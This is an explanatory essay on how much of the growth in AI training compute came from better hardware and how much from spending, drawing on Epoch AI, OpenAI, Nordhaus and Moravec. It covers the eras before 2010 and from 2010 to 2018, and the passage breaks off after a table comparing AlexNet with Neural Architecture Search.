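# How much of the growth in AI training compute came from better hardware, and how much from spending

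## What makes training compute grow, and how can the growth be divided into shares?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Models trained with more compute generally perform better. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a study of more than 120 models by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Chips improved throughout, and developers also bought more of them and ran them for longer. There are two reasonable ways to divide the growth between hardware and spending, and they give different answers.

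Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions, so a step that multiplies and then adds counts as two. FLOP measures the total amount of work. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations that a chip or a cluster of chips performs each second. AI training uses accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel, usually graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Nvidia's H100 GPU has a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, according to the manufacturer's figure cited in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of training-data filtering. Analysts often give the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. The larger model in *Apertus* (2025), an open language-model project, took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which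 would have taken a single H100 at peak speed about 216 years.

Researchers can estimate such a total from the model's design. A language model needs roughly two FLOP per parameter to process each token (a word or piece of a word), and about four more to work out how the parameters should change, which makes six FLOP per parameter per token. For Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the published figure. Researchers can also estimate the total from the hardware and the running time. Either method can be very inaccurate when developers disclose little. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts OpenAI's GPT-4 in a class of estimates that could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction. The totals also cover only the final training run, since developers seldom publish how much compute they used on experiments and failed attempts. Cottier,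 Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assumed that this other work brings the total to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run.

A growth rate can be stated as a yearly factor or a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year grows by gᵗ in t years, so it doubles when gᵗ = 2, which takes ln 2 / ln g years. At 4× a year, it doubles every six months, and at 1.4× a year, about every two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, in its November 2026 update, lists the same growth rate in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 as 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. A frontier model is one of the largest by training compute at its release. Cottier and colleagues count only the top ten.

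### Transistors, chip speed and price-performance

People often compare the growth of training compute with Moore's law, which describes how many components fit on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore explained that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each, until manufacturing defects push the cost up again. The number of components per chip at which each cost least was 50 in 1965 and had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Intel, which Moore co-founded, now states the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

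Extra transistors help a chip calculate faster, but its speed also depends on how designers use them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) attributes hardware gains partly to transistor density and partly to specialised design, including circuits for less precise number formats, which raised performance per dollar by up to a factor of ten. Many writers use "Moore's law" loosely to mean any steady progress in hardware. This matters over long periods, because doubling every 20 months for thirty years gives eight times as much growth as doubling every 24 months.

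For a question about money, the relevant measure is price-performance, the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses it in FLOP/s per dollar, with prices in 2024 dollars and speed at 32-bit precision, a standard format, though newer chips can use faster ones instead. Price can also be defined in different ways. In one of its series, Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the figure includes the surrounding equipment. Price-performance can improve because chips get faster, cheaper, or both. The rate of improvement varies with the period and the definition, and *Trends in AI* puts it at 1.49× a year since 2023.

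### Two ways of dividing the same growth

The physical division follows from how a training run works. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They fall short because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and because few workloads split evenly across thousands of chips. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large runs. In *Deep Ignorance*, H100s averaged 558 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 56% of peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 21% in steady running on Nvidia's newer B300, and 18% with slow restarts included. The B300 has a peak of 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so even the steady figure is only about 470 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip, less than the older H100s delivered.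 The two runs differ in much besides the chip, so they can't show which chip is better, but they do show that peak speed can be a poor guide to actual speed. Epoch AI leaves utilization out of its breakdown of compute growth because it had estimates for only 22 models, and those estimates rose by only about 1.1× a year.

The economic division has two factors:

training compute = dollars spent × computation per dollar

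Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of rented computing as the price per chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) times the number of chip-hours. *EngGPT2* (2026) provides an example for both formulas. It describes a language model that took about 250,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia A100s, each with a peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s, at a utilization of around 21% in the main phase. Multiplying these figures by 3,600 seconds per hour gives 5.9 × 10²² FLOP. The published total is slightly lower, at 5.7 × 10²², because utilization was lower in the last phase of training. At an assumed €2 per GPU-hour, the run cost €500,000, so each euro bought about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

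The two divisions differ in whether they include price. Let N be the number of chips, T the hours they run, S the peak FLOP per chip-hour, u the utilization and p the price of a chip-hour. The physical division treats compute as N × T × S × u, which doesn't include p. The other division multiplies spending, p × N × T, by computation per dollar, S × u / p. A higher price raises spending and lowers computation per dollar by the same factor, so p cancels when the two are multiplied. Each change in the table below doubles training compute.

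| Change | Physical division | Economic division |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many chips at the same price | More chips | More spending |
| The same chips for twice as long | Longer training | More spending |
| Chips twice as fast at the same price | Faster chips | More computation per dollar |
| Chips twice as fast at twice the price | Faster chips | More spending |
| Twice as many chips at half the price | More chips | More computation per dollar |
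| The same chips at twice the utilization | Higher utilization | More computation per dollar |

The fourth and fifth rows are the hardest to classify. The physical division counts the faster, more expensive chip as progress in hardware, but a developer with a fixed budget could buy only half as many and would get no more computation than before. It counts cheaper chips as an increase in quantity, although the developer has spent nothing extra. The economic division is therefore better for asking what would happen if budgets stopped growing, while the physical one suits questions about factories, electricity and the size of data centres. In the last row, computation per dollar rises although the hardware is the same, so a careful estimate of hardware's contribution should use price-performance and keep utilization separate.

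Longer training costs money too. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training a language model on 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Another 56 days would have doubled the bill. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but the chips lose value as better ones appear, and they can't be used for anything else while they train a model. Cottier and colleagues charge each run for the value its chips lose during training, at a rate of about 28% a year. By this method GPT-4 cost $40 million in hardware and energy, whereas buying the hardware cost about $800 million. The purchase price stays the same however long the run lasts, so an estimate of growth based on purchase prices would miss the money spent on longer training. Spending here means only the cost of the computing. It excludes salaries, which made up 29–49% of the development cost of the four models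 that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, because salaries don't pay for FLOP.

### Why the shares use logarithms

Suppose a developer uses four times as many chips, each twice as fast. Training compute grows eightfold, from one unit to eight. If we count the faster chips first, speed adds one unit and quantity adds six. If we count the extra chips first, quantity adds three and speed adds four. Speed's share of the increase is therefore one seventh or four sevenths, depending on an arbitrary order, since both changes happened together.

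Logarithms remove the problem by turning multiplication into addition. An eightfold rise is three doublings, of which two came from the number of chips and one from their speed. The shares are two thirds and one third in either order. The base of the logarithm makes no difference, and if growth is steady, neither does the length of the period. With g as the yearly growth factor of training compute and h as that of hardware,

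hardware share = ln h / ln g

In the economic division h is the growth factor of price-performance, and in the physical one it is that of speed per chip. There is a shortcut for anyone who knows the doubling times. Since a doubling time D equals ln 2 / ln g, the logarithm of a growth factor is ln 2 / D. Put this into the formula for both quantities and ln 2 cancels:

hardware share = doubling time of compute / doubling time of hardware

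If training compute doubles every six months and hardware performance doubles every two years, hardware performance goes through a quarter of a doubling each time compute doubles.

In a hypothetical case, training compute grows 4× a year and price-performance grows 1.4×. The hardware share is ln 1.4 / ln 4 = 0.336 / 1.386, or about 24%. The shortcut of dividing the doubling times, 6 months for compute and 24.7 months for price-performance, gives the same result. Spending grows 4 / 1.4, or about 2.9×, a year and accounts for the other 76%. After five years, compute has grown 1,024-fold, price-performance 5.4-fold and spending 190-fold. The 24% share is still substantial, because without better hardware the final training run would have cost more than five times as much. If spending stayed level and price-performance kept growing at the same rate, compute would grow only 1.4× a year. The hardware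 share would then be 100% even though hardware was improving no faster than before, so a high share doesn't show that hardware is improving rapidly.

The same data can put the hardware share at about half or about 30%, depending on how the growth is divided. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports trends fitted to 57 leading AI machines from 2019 to 2025. Their computing speed grew 2.5× a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6×, while the cost of the hardware grew 1.9×. On the physical division, better chips account for about half of the growth. On the economic division, speed per dollar improved by 2.5 / 1.9, or 1.3× a year, which makes the hardware share about 30%. The economic share is smaller because the cost of the machines per chip rose by nearly a fifth each year. These costs are partly estimates, which Pilz and colleagues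 expect to be within a factor of three in 90% of cases. The figures also describe whole machines and leave out how long each training run lasted.

### Bookkeeping and causes

Climate researchers have long split carbon emissions in a similar way. In *3.1. Introduction*, from a report on emissions scenarios, the United Nations climate panel (IPCC) expresses emissions as the product of population, income per person, energy per unit of income, and carbon per unit of energy. The growth rates of these four terms add up to the growth rate of emissions. The IPCC warns, however, that the terms are neither fundamental driving forces nor generally independent of one another. Economists face the same limit when they divide a country's growth among labour, capital and technology. In *Notes on Growth Accounting*, Barro (1998) calls this a preliminary step towards explaining growth, most useful when whatever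 drives the inputs is largely separate from whatever drives technological change.

That condition probably fails for training compute. Money spent on AI chips helps pay for the design of better ones, so *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats investment as paying for both hardware and hardware research. Intel similarly describes Moore's law as a target that it and its competitors worked to meet. Better hardware can also increase spending, because cheaper computation can make a large training run worth paying for. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which investment paid for better machines, the machines produced more capable AI, and the results attracted more investment. Heavy demand can also raise chip prices, in which case growth in spending slows the growth of price-performance.

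So if developers had never raised their budgets, compute in the invented example might have grown more slowly than the 1.4× a year behind hardware's 24% share, because chipmakers would have had fewer sales to finance research. Spending, which accounts for the other 76%, might also have grown more slowly if chips had stagnated, because the same models would have cost far more and some might never have seemed worth training.

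## Did training compute grow through better hardware alone before 2010?

Two studies found that training compute doubled roughly every two years before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) took off around 2010. Hardware improved at roughly the same rate, so in terms of money it probably accounts for nearly all of the growth over the period as a whole, although the evidence is thin and neither study looked at spending. Crediting hardware is misleading in physical terms, because the computers that most AI researchers used hardly got faster for about thirty years. They got much cheaper, and researchers could afford to run them for longer.

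### The two measurements

In 2019 OpenAI published an addendum that extended its study of training compute back to 1959, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. Compute doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. Epoch AI counts ten papers in the addendum. OpenAI's researchers rebuilt the old models in code and counted the operations where they could, but many papers lacked details of the computers involved. The researchers aimed only for the right order of magnitude for these older systems, compared with a factor of two or three for systems after 2012.

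Errors of that size have a limited effect on the estimated doubling time because the period is so long. Doubling every two years from 1959 to 2012 multiplies compute by about 95 million. If the estimate for the earliest system were ten times too low and the one for the latest ten times too high, the real growth would be a hundred times smaller, and the doubling time would be 32 months. If both errors were reversed, it would be 19 months. Both figures are much longer than the modern doubling time of five or six months, but the range between them is too wide to tell whether compute grew faster or slower than hardware improved.

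Epoch AI's estimate for the years before 2010 rests on only 19 systems. The researchers plotted the logarithm of each system's compute against its publication date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The result was 21.3 months. The paper's abstract gives roughly 20 months and its conclusion 18, which is some indication of how loosely to take the number. Two other selections of systems gave similar results:

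| Systems in the fit | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2–31.3 months | 0.77 |
| All, 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6–25.0 months | 0.83 |
| Record-setters only, 1952–2009 | 10 | 19.9 months | 14.4–30.4 months | 0.83 |

The three selections share many systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent selections would be. A record-setter is a system that used more compute than any before it. R² is the share of the variation in the logarithm of compute that the line accounts for, so a value of 0.77 leaves 23% unexplained. That is a lot of scatter, because the line climbs by nearly ten orders of magnitude. If the 19 systems were spread evenly across the period, a typical one would lie about a factor of 30 above or below the line.

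Epoch AI calculated the intervals by refitting the line 1,000 times on resampled data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. OpenAI allowed a wider margin, an order of magnitude, for systems of similar age. Independent errors would already show up as scatter around the line, but an error that pushed all the oldest estimates in the same direction would change the line's slope without showing up as scatter.

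The oldest systems are also very different from the later ones. InfoQ (2022) reports that the series starts with Theseus, Claude Shannon's maze-solving robot of 1952. According to Our World in Data, Theseus stored simple binary states in relay circuits and learned from 40 data points, one for each wall of its maze. A count of floating-point operations means little for such a device, yet systems at the far end of a trend line have the most influence on its slope.

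The 19 systems are also not a random sample. To qualify, a system had to involve learning, report experimental results, advance the state of the art, and pass at least one test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Epoch AI warns that this favours academic papers in English over closed commercial systems. It also expects that a larger dataset would make the early doubling time slightly longer, because minor experiments tend to use little compute, and those from recent decades are easier to find than those from the 1960s.

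### Inferring hardware's share from two slopes

The case for hardware alone rests on the similarity between two growth rates. Training compute doubled about every 20 months, while Moore's law has transistor counts doubling about every 24. Because neither rate accounts for price, their similarity is consistent with constant spending per training run, but also with budgets rising while programs used their machines less efficiently.

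Even if the comparison is fair, the answer depends on how fast hardware is assumed to improve. If compute doubles every 20 months and hardware every 24, the hardware share is 20/24, or 83%. But the economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, takes Moore's law to mean a doubling every 18 months, which makes the share 20/18, or 111%. A share above 100% means that hardware improved faster than compute grew, so spending per run must have fallen.

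If hardware doubled every 24 months, spending per run would have doubled every ten years and risen about 50-fold between 1952 and 2009. If hardware doubled every 18 months, spending per run would have halved every fifteen years and fallen by a factor of 14 over the same period. Uncertainty about compute has a similar effect. With the hardware doubling time fixed at 24 months, hardware's share of the growth ranges from 68% to 130% across Epoch AI's interval of 16 to 31 months for the compute doubling time.

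Nordhaus estimated the cost of computation, which neither version of Moore's law measures, from the prices and performance of 253 computing devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. He included estimated operating costs plus annual interest and depreciation, each 10% of the machine's price, spread over 2,000 hours of use. After adjusting for inflation, the cost of a computation fell 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, which compound continuously, so the cost halved about every 22.5 months until 1980 and about every 13 months afterward.

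In *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) found a similar pattern in 150 computers. The computing speed that $1,000 could buy rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years, and rose faster afterwards. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), an earlier version of Nordhaus's work took much of its data from Moravec, so the two series aren't fully independent.

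The measured rate of hardware improvement also depends on the unit. Moravec measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions (basic processor commands) per second. AI Impacts compared several datasets and concluded that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, doubling every 18 months. FLOP/s per dollar had grown tenfold only every 7.7 years, doubling every 28 months. The slower figure comes from a single analysis, but it is a more natural comparison because it is based on FLOP, the unit of training compute. The table compares each measure with a 20-month doubling of compute.

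| Measure of hardware progress | Doubling time | Hardware share | Implied spending per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per dollar since the 1940s, from AI Impacts | 27.8 months | 72% | Doubles every 6 years |
| Moore's law at two years | 24 months | 83% | Doubles every 10 years |
| Cost of computation, 1945–1980, from Nordhaus | 22.5 months | 89% | Doubles every 15 years |
| Moore's law at 18 months, or MIPS per dollar from AI Impacts | 18 months | 111% | Halves every 15 years |
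| Cost of computation after 1980, from Nordhaus | 13 months | 154% | Halves every 3 years |

Hardware accounts for most of the growth on every measure. It is less clear whether spending per run rose or fell, and the direction may have changed around 1980. The last row is tentative because it assumes that compute kept doubling every 20 months while hardware sped up, and nobody has measured the compute trend separately for those decades.

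If better hardware drove all of the growth in training compute, that growth should have slowed and sped up as hardware progress did. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computation fell only about 22% a year in the decade after 1975 and about 74% a year in the decade after 1985. At constant spending, training compute would have grown about ninefold in the first decade and about 1,700-fold in the second. A change that large should be visible in good data, but 19 systems over 57 years is only about three per decade, too few to fit much more than a straight line.

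### Moravec's "big freeze"

Moravec, who worked in the field at the time, recalled in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS". He called this the big freeze. Each year the same money bought much more computing power, but AI researchers bought cheaper computers, and the two changes cancelled out.

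The table follows his machine-by-machine account. Its price for the 1970s comes from *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of his book on robots.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1990s supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
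| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec attributes the falling prices mostly to funding. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the American government kept up moderate support in case AI suddenly succeeded. Military research money shrank at the end of the Vietnam war, and laboratories kept using ageing equipment. In the late 1970s Stanford's AI laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS machine as a gift from the manufacturer, which it had helped with the design. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but by then more groups were sharing it.

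The freeze in computing speed ended in 1990, when machines could hardly get any cheaper. The price of a typical AI computer stopped falling, so better hardware meant faster machines, and the speed available to a program doubled every year. Moravec puts it at 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998, and a later version of his chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, reaches 1,000 MIPS in 2000. His dates vary slightly between texts. *Power and Presence* gives 30 MIPS in 1995 and only "over 100" in 1997.

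Chess was the main exception. It was good publicity, so IBM, Cray, AT&T and other companies lent chess programmers their best machines or built special ones. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rates Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS for chess, some 6,000 times the speed of the typical AI machine of 1998. AI researchers could therefore use far faster machines when someone paid for them, but hardly any of this would count as training compute. Deep Blue's builders tuned its scoring of positions with the help of grandmasters, and the machine used its speed to search for moves during a game.

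In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned this whole account by asking whether it described the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one available to anyone in the field. If it was the fastest, Hanson wrote, Moravec had to show what that machine was between 1960 and 1990, and some AI researchers had used large parallel computers before 1990. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a supercomputer and that only a few exceptional areas had access to one. The objection matters here because the training-compute studies are based on notable systems, which may have run on better machines than the typical researcher had.

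### Speed and running time

Moravec's account, in which AI programs had about 1 MIPS in both 1960 and 1990, can be consistent with data in which training compute grew by a factor of more than 100,000 between those years. MIPS measures speed, while training compute is the total number of operations, so a machine of the same speed can supply more training compute by running for longer.

Epoch AI's line starts at about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 and doubles every 21.3 months. The table shows how long the runs would have had to be in three later years, calculated by dividing the line's value by the speed of Moravec's typical machine. This assumes, for simplicity, that one instruction performs one floating-point operation.

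| Year | Training compute on the line | Typical machine | Implied running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 7 × 10⁵ FLOP | 1 MIPS | Under a second |
| 1990 | 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 1 MIPS | About a day |
| 1998 | 2 × 10¹² FLOP | 500 MIPS | About an hour |

The assumption puts the machines' speed on the high side. Nordhaus's rough conversion factors imply about three instructions per floating-point operation, which would make the 1990 run last three days instead of one. Neither length is implausible, so machines could have stayed at the same speed for thirty years while training runs grew from about a second to a day or a few days.

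Researchers did run programs for that long, and longer. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec said that he and many others had run learning programs on a few dozen machines at a time, for weeks over holidays. In 1992 he had a 20-MIPS workstation. Thirty such machines running for two weeks would execute about 7 × 10¹⁴ instructions, roughly 10,000 times what one of them could do in an hour. That is more than the operation count that Epoch AI's line reaches at the end of the 2000s, though an instruction usually does less than a floating-point operation.

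A better-documented run comes from outside machine learning. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP found a proof that mathematicians had sought for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer at Argonne National Laboratory. That is about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions. The search involved no learning, so it doesn't belong in the data on training runs, but it shows that a research group could run a program on an ordinary machine for more than a month.

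Long runs were possible much earlier too. By 1958 Arthur Samuel had a checkers program on an IBM 704 that learned how to score board positions and later beat a Connecticut champion. At up to 1 MIPS, that machine could execute up to 3.6 billion instructions in an hour, about 5,000 times the compute on Epoch AI's line for 1960. The line is therefore a poor guide to what machines of the time could do, and its early values depend heavily on how small the chosen experiments were. These cases show that running time could vary enough to explain the gap. It is harder to say whether the typical run lengthened from a second to a day, since few early papers reported training time.

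If the machines used for training hardly got faster between 1960 and 1990, the two ways of dividing growth give nearly opposite answers for that period. In the physical division, almost all of the growth came from longer runs or from using several machines at once. In the economic division, 99% of the growth came from better hardware, and spending per run barely changed, because Nordhaus's rates by decade imply that the cost of computation fell about 110,000-fold over those thirty years, while compute on Epoch AI's trend line rose about 120,000-fold.

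Moravec's prices suggest that spending rose somewhat more. If the price of a machine of about the same speed fell from, say, $3 million to $1,000, computing became 3,000 times cheaper, which would put hardware's share of the growth at about 70%. But these prices are rounded and not adjusted for inflation, and the machines of 1960 offered only a fraction of a MIPS. Correcting for either inflation or the slower machines would raise hardware's share.

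After 1990 the pattern reversed, with machine speed doubling every 12 months and training compute about every 20. The increase in speed was more than enough to explain the whole rise in compute, and training runs on the trend line would have become shorter. Researchers who ran machines for weeks in the 1990s were evidently well above that line, which is another reason not to read much into any one decade of the trend.

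### Why budgets did not rise

If hardware supplied nearly all of the growth, we need to explain why AI researchers didn't also spend more, as they did later. OpenAI thought the early trend was probably due to both limits on how much compute a project could use at the time and limited willingness to pay for larger experiments. It said that the data alone couldn't support a strong conclusion. There is some independent evidence for both factors.

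The best example of a limit on usable compute is the Connection Machine, a parallel computer of the 1980s and early 1990s that linked thousands of tiny processors in a grid. Moravec told Hanson that during a sabbatical at its manufacturer in 1992, he tried half a dozen ways of fitting a robot-mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long passing data to each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, the equivalent of two workstations like his own. He said that others had the same experience and that the Connection Machines in AI laboratories got very little use. Spending more on processors would therefore not have let those laboratories do much more training.

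The cost of the final training run can't have been much of an obstacle. Nordhaus's assumptions about interest, depreciation and hours of use imply that an hour on a computer costs one ten-thousandth of its purchase price, excluding operating costs. An hour on a $3 million machine in 1960 would therefore cost $300, and the training run on Epoch AI's trend line would take under a second and cost about six cents. In 1990, a day-long run would cost between $2 and $25, depending on whether it used a $1,000 personal computer or a $10,000 workstation. Laboratories had trouble affording the machines, but once they had one, they could have trained far larger models than those on the trend line for little money.

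AI researchers may not have tried to use more compute partly because many of them saw no point. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the early 1970s the orthodox view in AI was that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, thought what was missing was theory, and joked that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Hanson added that many researchers deliberately avoided problems such as vision and speech because they expected computing power to limit them, and chose problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Researchers who believed this had little reason to ask for a bigger computer or to leave one running for a month.

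People did pay for faster machines when they expected a return. Besides chess, Moravec names oil exploration and intelligence gathering as fields whose pattern-recognition programs kept access to the largest computers. Companies and agencies seldom published this work, so a dataset of academic papers would mostly miss it. If some of those programs were large learning systems, the early record understates both how much compute the biggest training runs used and how much some organisations were willing to spend.

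Academic AI could also have concentrated its money at fewer sites. Moravec estimated that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would have increased each remaining researcher's computing power a hundredfold, equal to about seven years of hardware progress at the 1990s pace. He thought the political reaction would have cut the field's funding by 90%. Hanson replied that even then, each remaining researcher would have had more computing power than before. Moravec answered that progress also depended on many people trying many things, and that ten researchers with supercomputers couldn't do enough trial and error. So the field could have had much larger training runs on the same total budget by supporting fewer researchers, but it preferred to support more of them.

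OpenAI found that AI's booms and the "AI winters" that followed, when funders lost interest, had only a small effect on how much compute learning systems used. This fits with training runs that cost a few dollars, because a laboratory that lost a grant could still run them overnight on the computer it had. It also fits with Moravec's account, in which budget cuts pushed researchers onto cheaper machines that were no slower than the old ones.

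But the finding may just reflect how little data there is. A slump that halved spending per training run would lower compute by one doubling, or about 20 months of growth on the trend. A typical system in Epoch AI's sample may lie a factor of 30, or about five doublings, from the trend line, and OpenAI's sample was even smaller. A funding winter would have been visible in either series only if it had cut training spending very deeply and for a long time.

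## Why did training compute outrun hardware progress between 2010 and 2018?

Training compute outran hardware after 2010 mainly because developers spread each run over more chips. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning in 2012, trained on two GPUs. Five years later, one game-playing system used about 5,000 chips, while GPUs had become only a few times faster. Developers had to be willing to pay for those chips, and they also needed ways to train one model on many chips at once, few of which worked well until about 2016. The best-known estimate, from OpenAI, is that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is probably too fast for the period as a whole.

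### From CPUs to a few GPUs

Most early researchers trained their models on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, which run a few streams of varied instructions quickly. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying big grids of numbers. GPUs, chips originally designed for video games, suit this work because they do many calculations in parallel.

In its 2022 study, Epoch AI traces the case for training large models on GPUs to 2005 and the first image networks trained on them to 2006. It judges that large models were already commonly trained on GPUs by 2010, whereas OpenAI describes GPU use in machine learning as uncommon before 2012. Both can be right if the people with the largest networks switched to GPUs first. The choice of start date hardly affects the measured growth rate, since Epoch AI's doubling time is 5.6 months counting from 2010 and 5.7 months counting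 from 2012.

Whether the switch to GPUs counts as hardware progress is less clear. It increased the computation a dollar bought, so if growth is divided between hardware and spending, the switch belongs with hardware. But GPUs were already on sale to gamers, and researchers gained by choosing a different product. A field can make that switch only once, and afterward its hardware improves only as fast as GPUs do.

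Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) puts growth in training compute at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and the improvement in GPU price-performance at 0.12. At those rates, compute would grow by 5.6 orders of magnitude over eight years, and better GPUs would supply about one of them, or 17%. If moving from CPUs to GPUs gave a further tenfold gain per dollar, a round number chosen for illustration, hardware's share would be about 35%. The switch adds nothing in comparisons that start with AlexNet, which already ran on GPUs.

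The growth pattern also suggests that the switch explains only a small part of the acceleration. A one-off gain should raise compute once, after which growth should return to its old rate. Epoch AI found no noticeable jump around 2010, and the faster growth lasted until its data ended in 2022. Gradual adoption could spread the jump over a few years, but it couldn't sustain the faster growth for twelve years.

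GPUs changed who could do a large training run. In Epoch AI's data on the number of chips per model, two language models from June 2007 used 400 and 1,500 processors. The larger one took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about three times as much as AlexNet, which a University of Toronto group trained five years later on two graphics cards in under a week. The programs were very different, so the comparison is loose, but a university group could afford two cards more easily than 1,500 processors.

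### Why money could not buy much larger runs at first

OpenAI groups the years after 2012 into periods by how many chips a typical large run used. It measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The table converts OpenAI's ranges to FLOP.

| Period | GPUs per run | Peak speed per GPU | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 1–8 | 1–2 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
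| 2014–2016 | 10–100 | 5–10 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 9 × 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The early training runs were very cheap. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five to six days. If a GPU lasts two years, as Epoch AI assumes in its cost study, the run used less than 1% of the GPUs' working life, or about $15 worth even at $1,000 per GPU. A laboratory could have afforded a hundred times as much computation but would have struggled to use it.

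Developers usually split a training run across chips through data parallelism. Each chip holds a copy of the model and processes part of a batch, the group of examples used for each adjustment of the model's parameters. The chips then exchange and average their results, and all make the same adjustment. If a developer adds chips without enlarging the batch, each chip has less to do and spends more of its time exchanging results. A larger batch keeps the chips busy but still produces only one adjustment. Beyond a certain size, extra examples barely change the average, so the additional computation is largely wasted. According to OpenAI, these diminishing returns gave developers little reason to attempt larger runs in 2014–2016. Using a few chips for longer was also impractical, since AlexNet's two GPUs would have needed about 82 years to match one of the largest runs of 2016.

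In 2016 and 2017, developers got past this limit by learning to train with much larger batches or by choosing methods that split naturally into separate jobs. In one such method, architecture search, a program proposes many network designs, trains each one and uses the scores to propose better designs. The training runs need little communication with each other, so hundreds of chips can work on them at once. In another, expert iteration, a game-playing program looks ahead through possible moves to find better ones than its network would pick unaided, and the network then learns to imitate those choices. Thousands of games can run at the same time. Epoch AI lists 5,064 chips for AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind used 5,000 of them to play games and 64 to train the network.

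Better hardware also helped in ways that single-chip speed doesn't measure. Google built its TPUs for neural networks, and faster links between chips, called interconnects, cut the time chips spent waiting for each other. The physical division counts the resulting growth as growth in the number of chips, although some of it depended on progress in engineering. OpenAI also pointed out that the gains from the new methods could multiply, since an architecture search can train many networks at once and spread each of them over many chips.

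Most researchers didn't immediately start using more chips. In Epoch AI's data, several notable vision models from 2015 were still trained on a single chip, including U-Net, a widely used network for medical images. The number of chips grew mainly in the largest projects.

### AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search

Two runs in OpenAI's appendix, AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search, illustrate how much of the growth came from hardware and how much from spending. Neural Architecture Search, a Google project from November 2016, used 800 GPUs for 28 days. OpenAI assumed 33% utilization for both runs.

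| Factor | AlexNet | Neural Architecture Search | Increase | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 2 | 800 | 400× | 70% |
| Peak speed per GPU | 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 2.7× | 11% |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 28 days | 5.1× | 19% |
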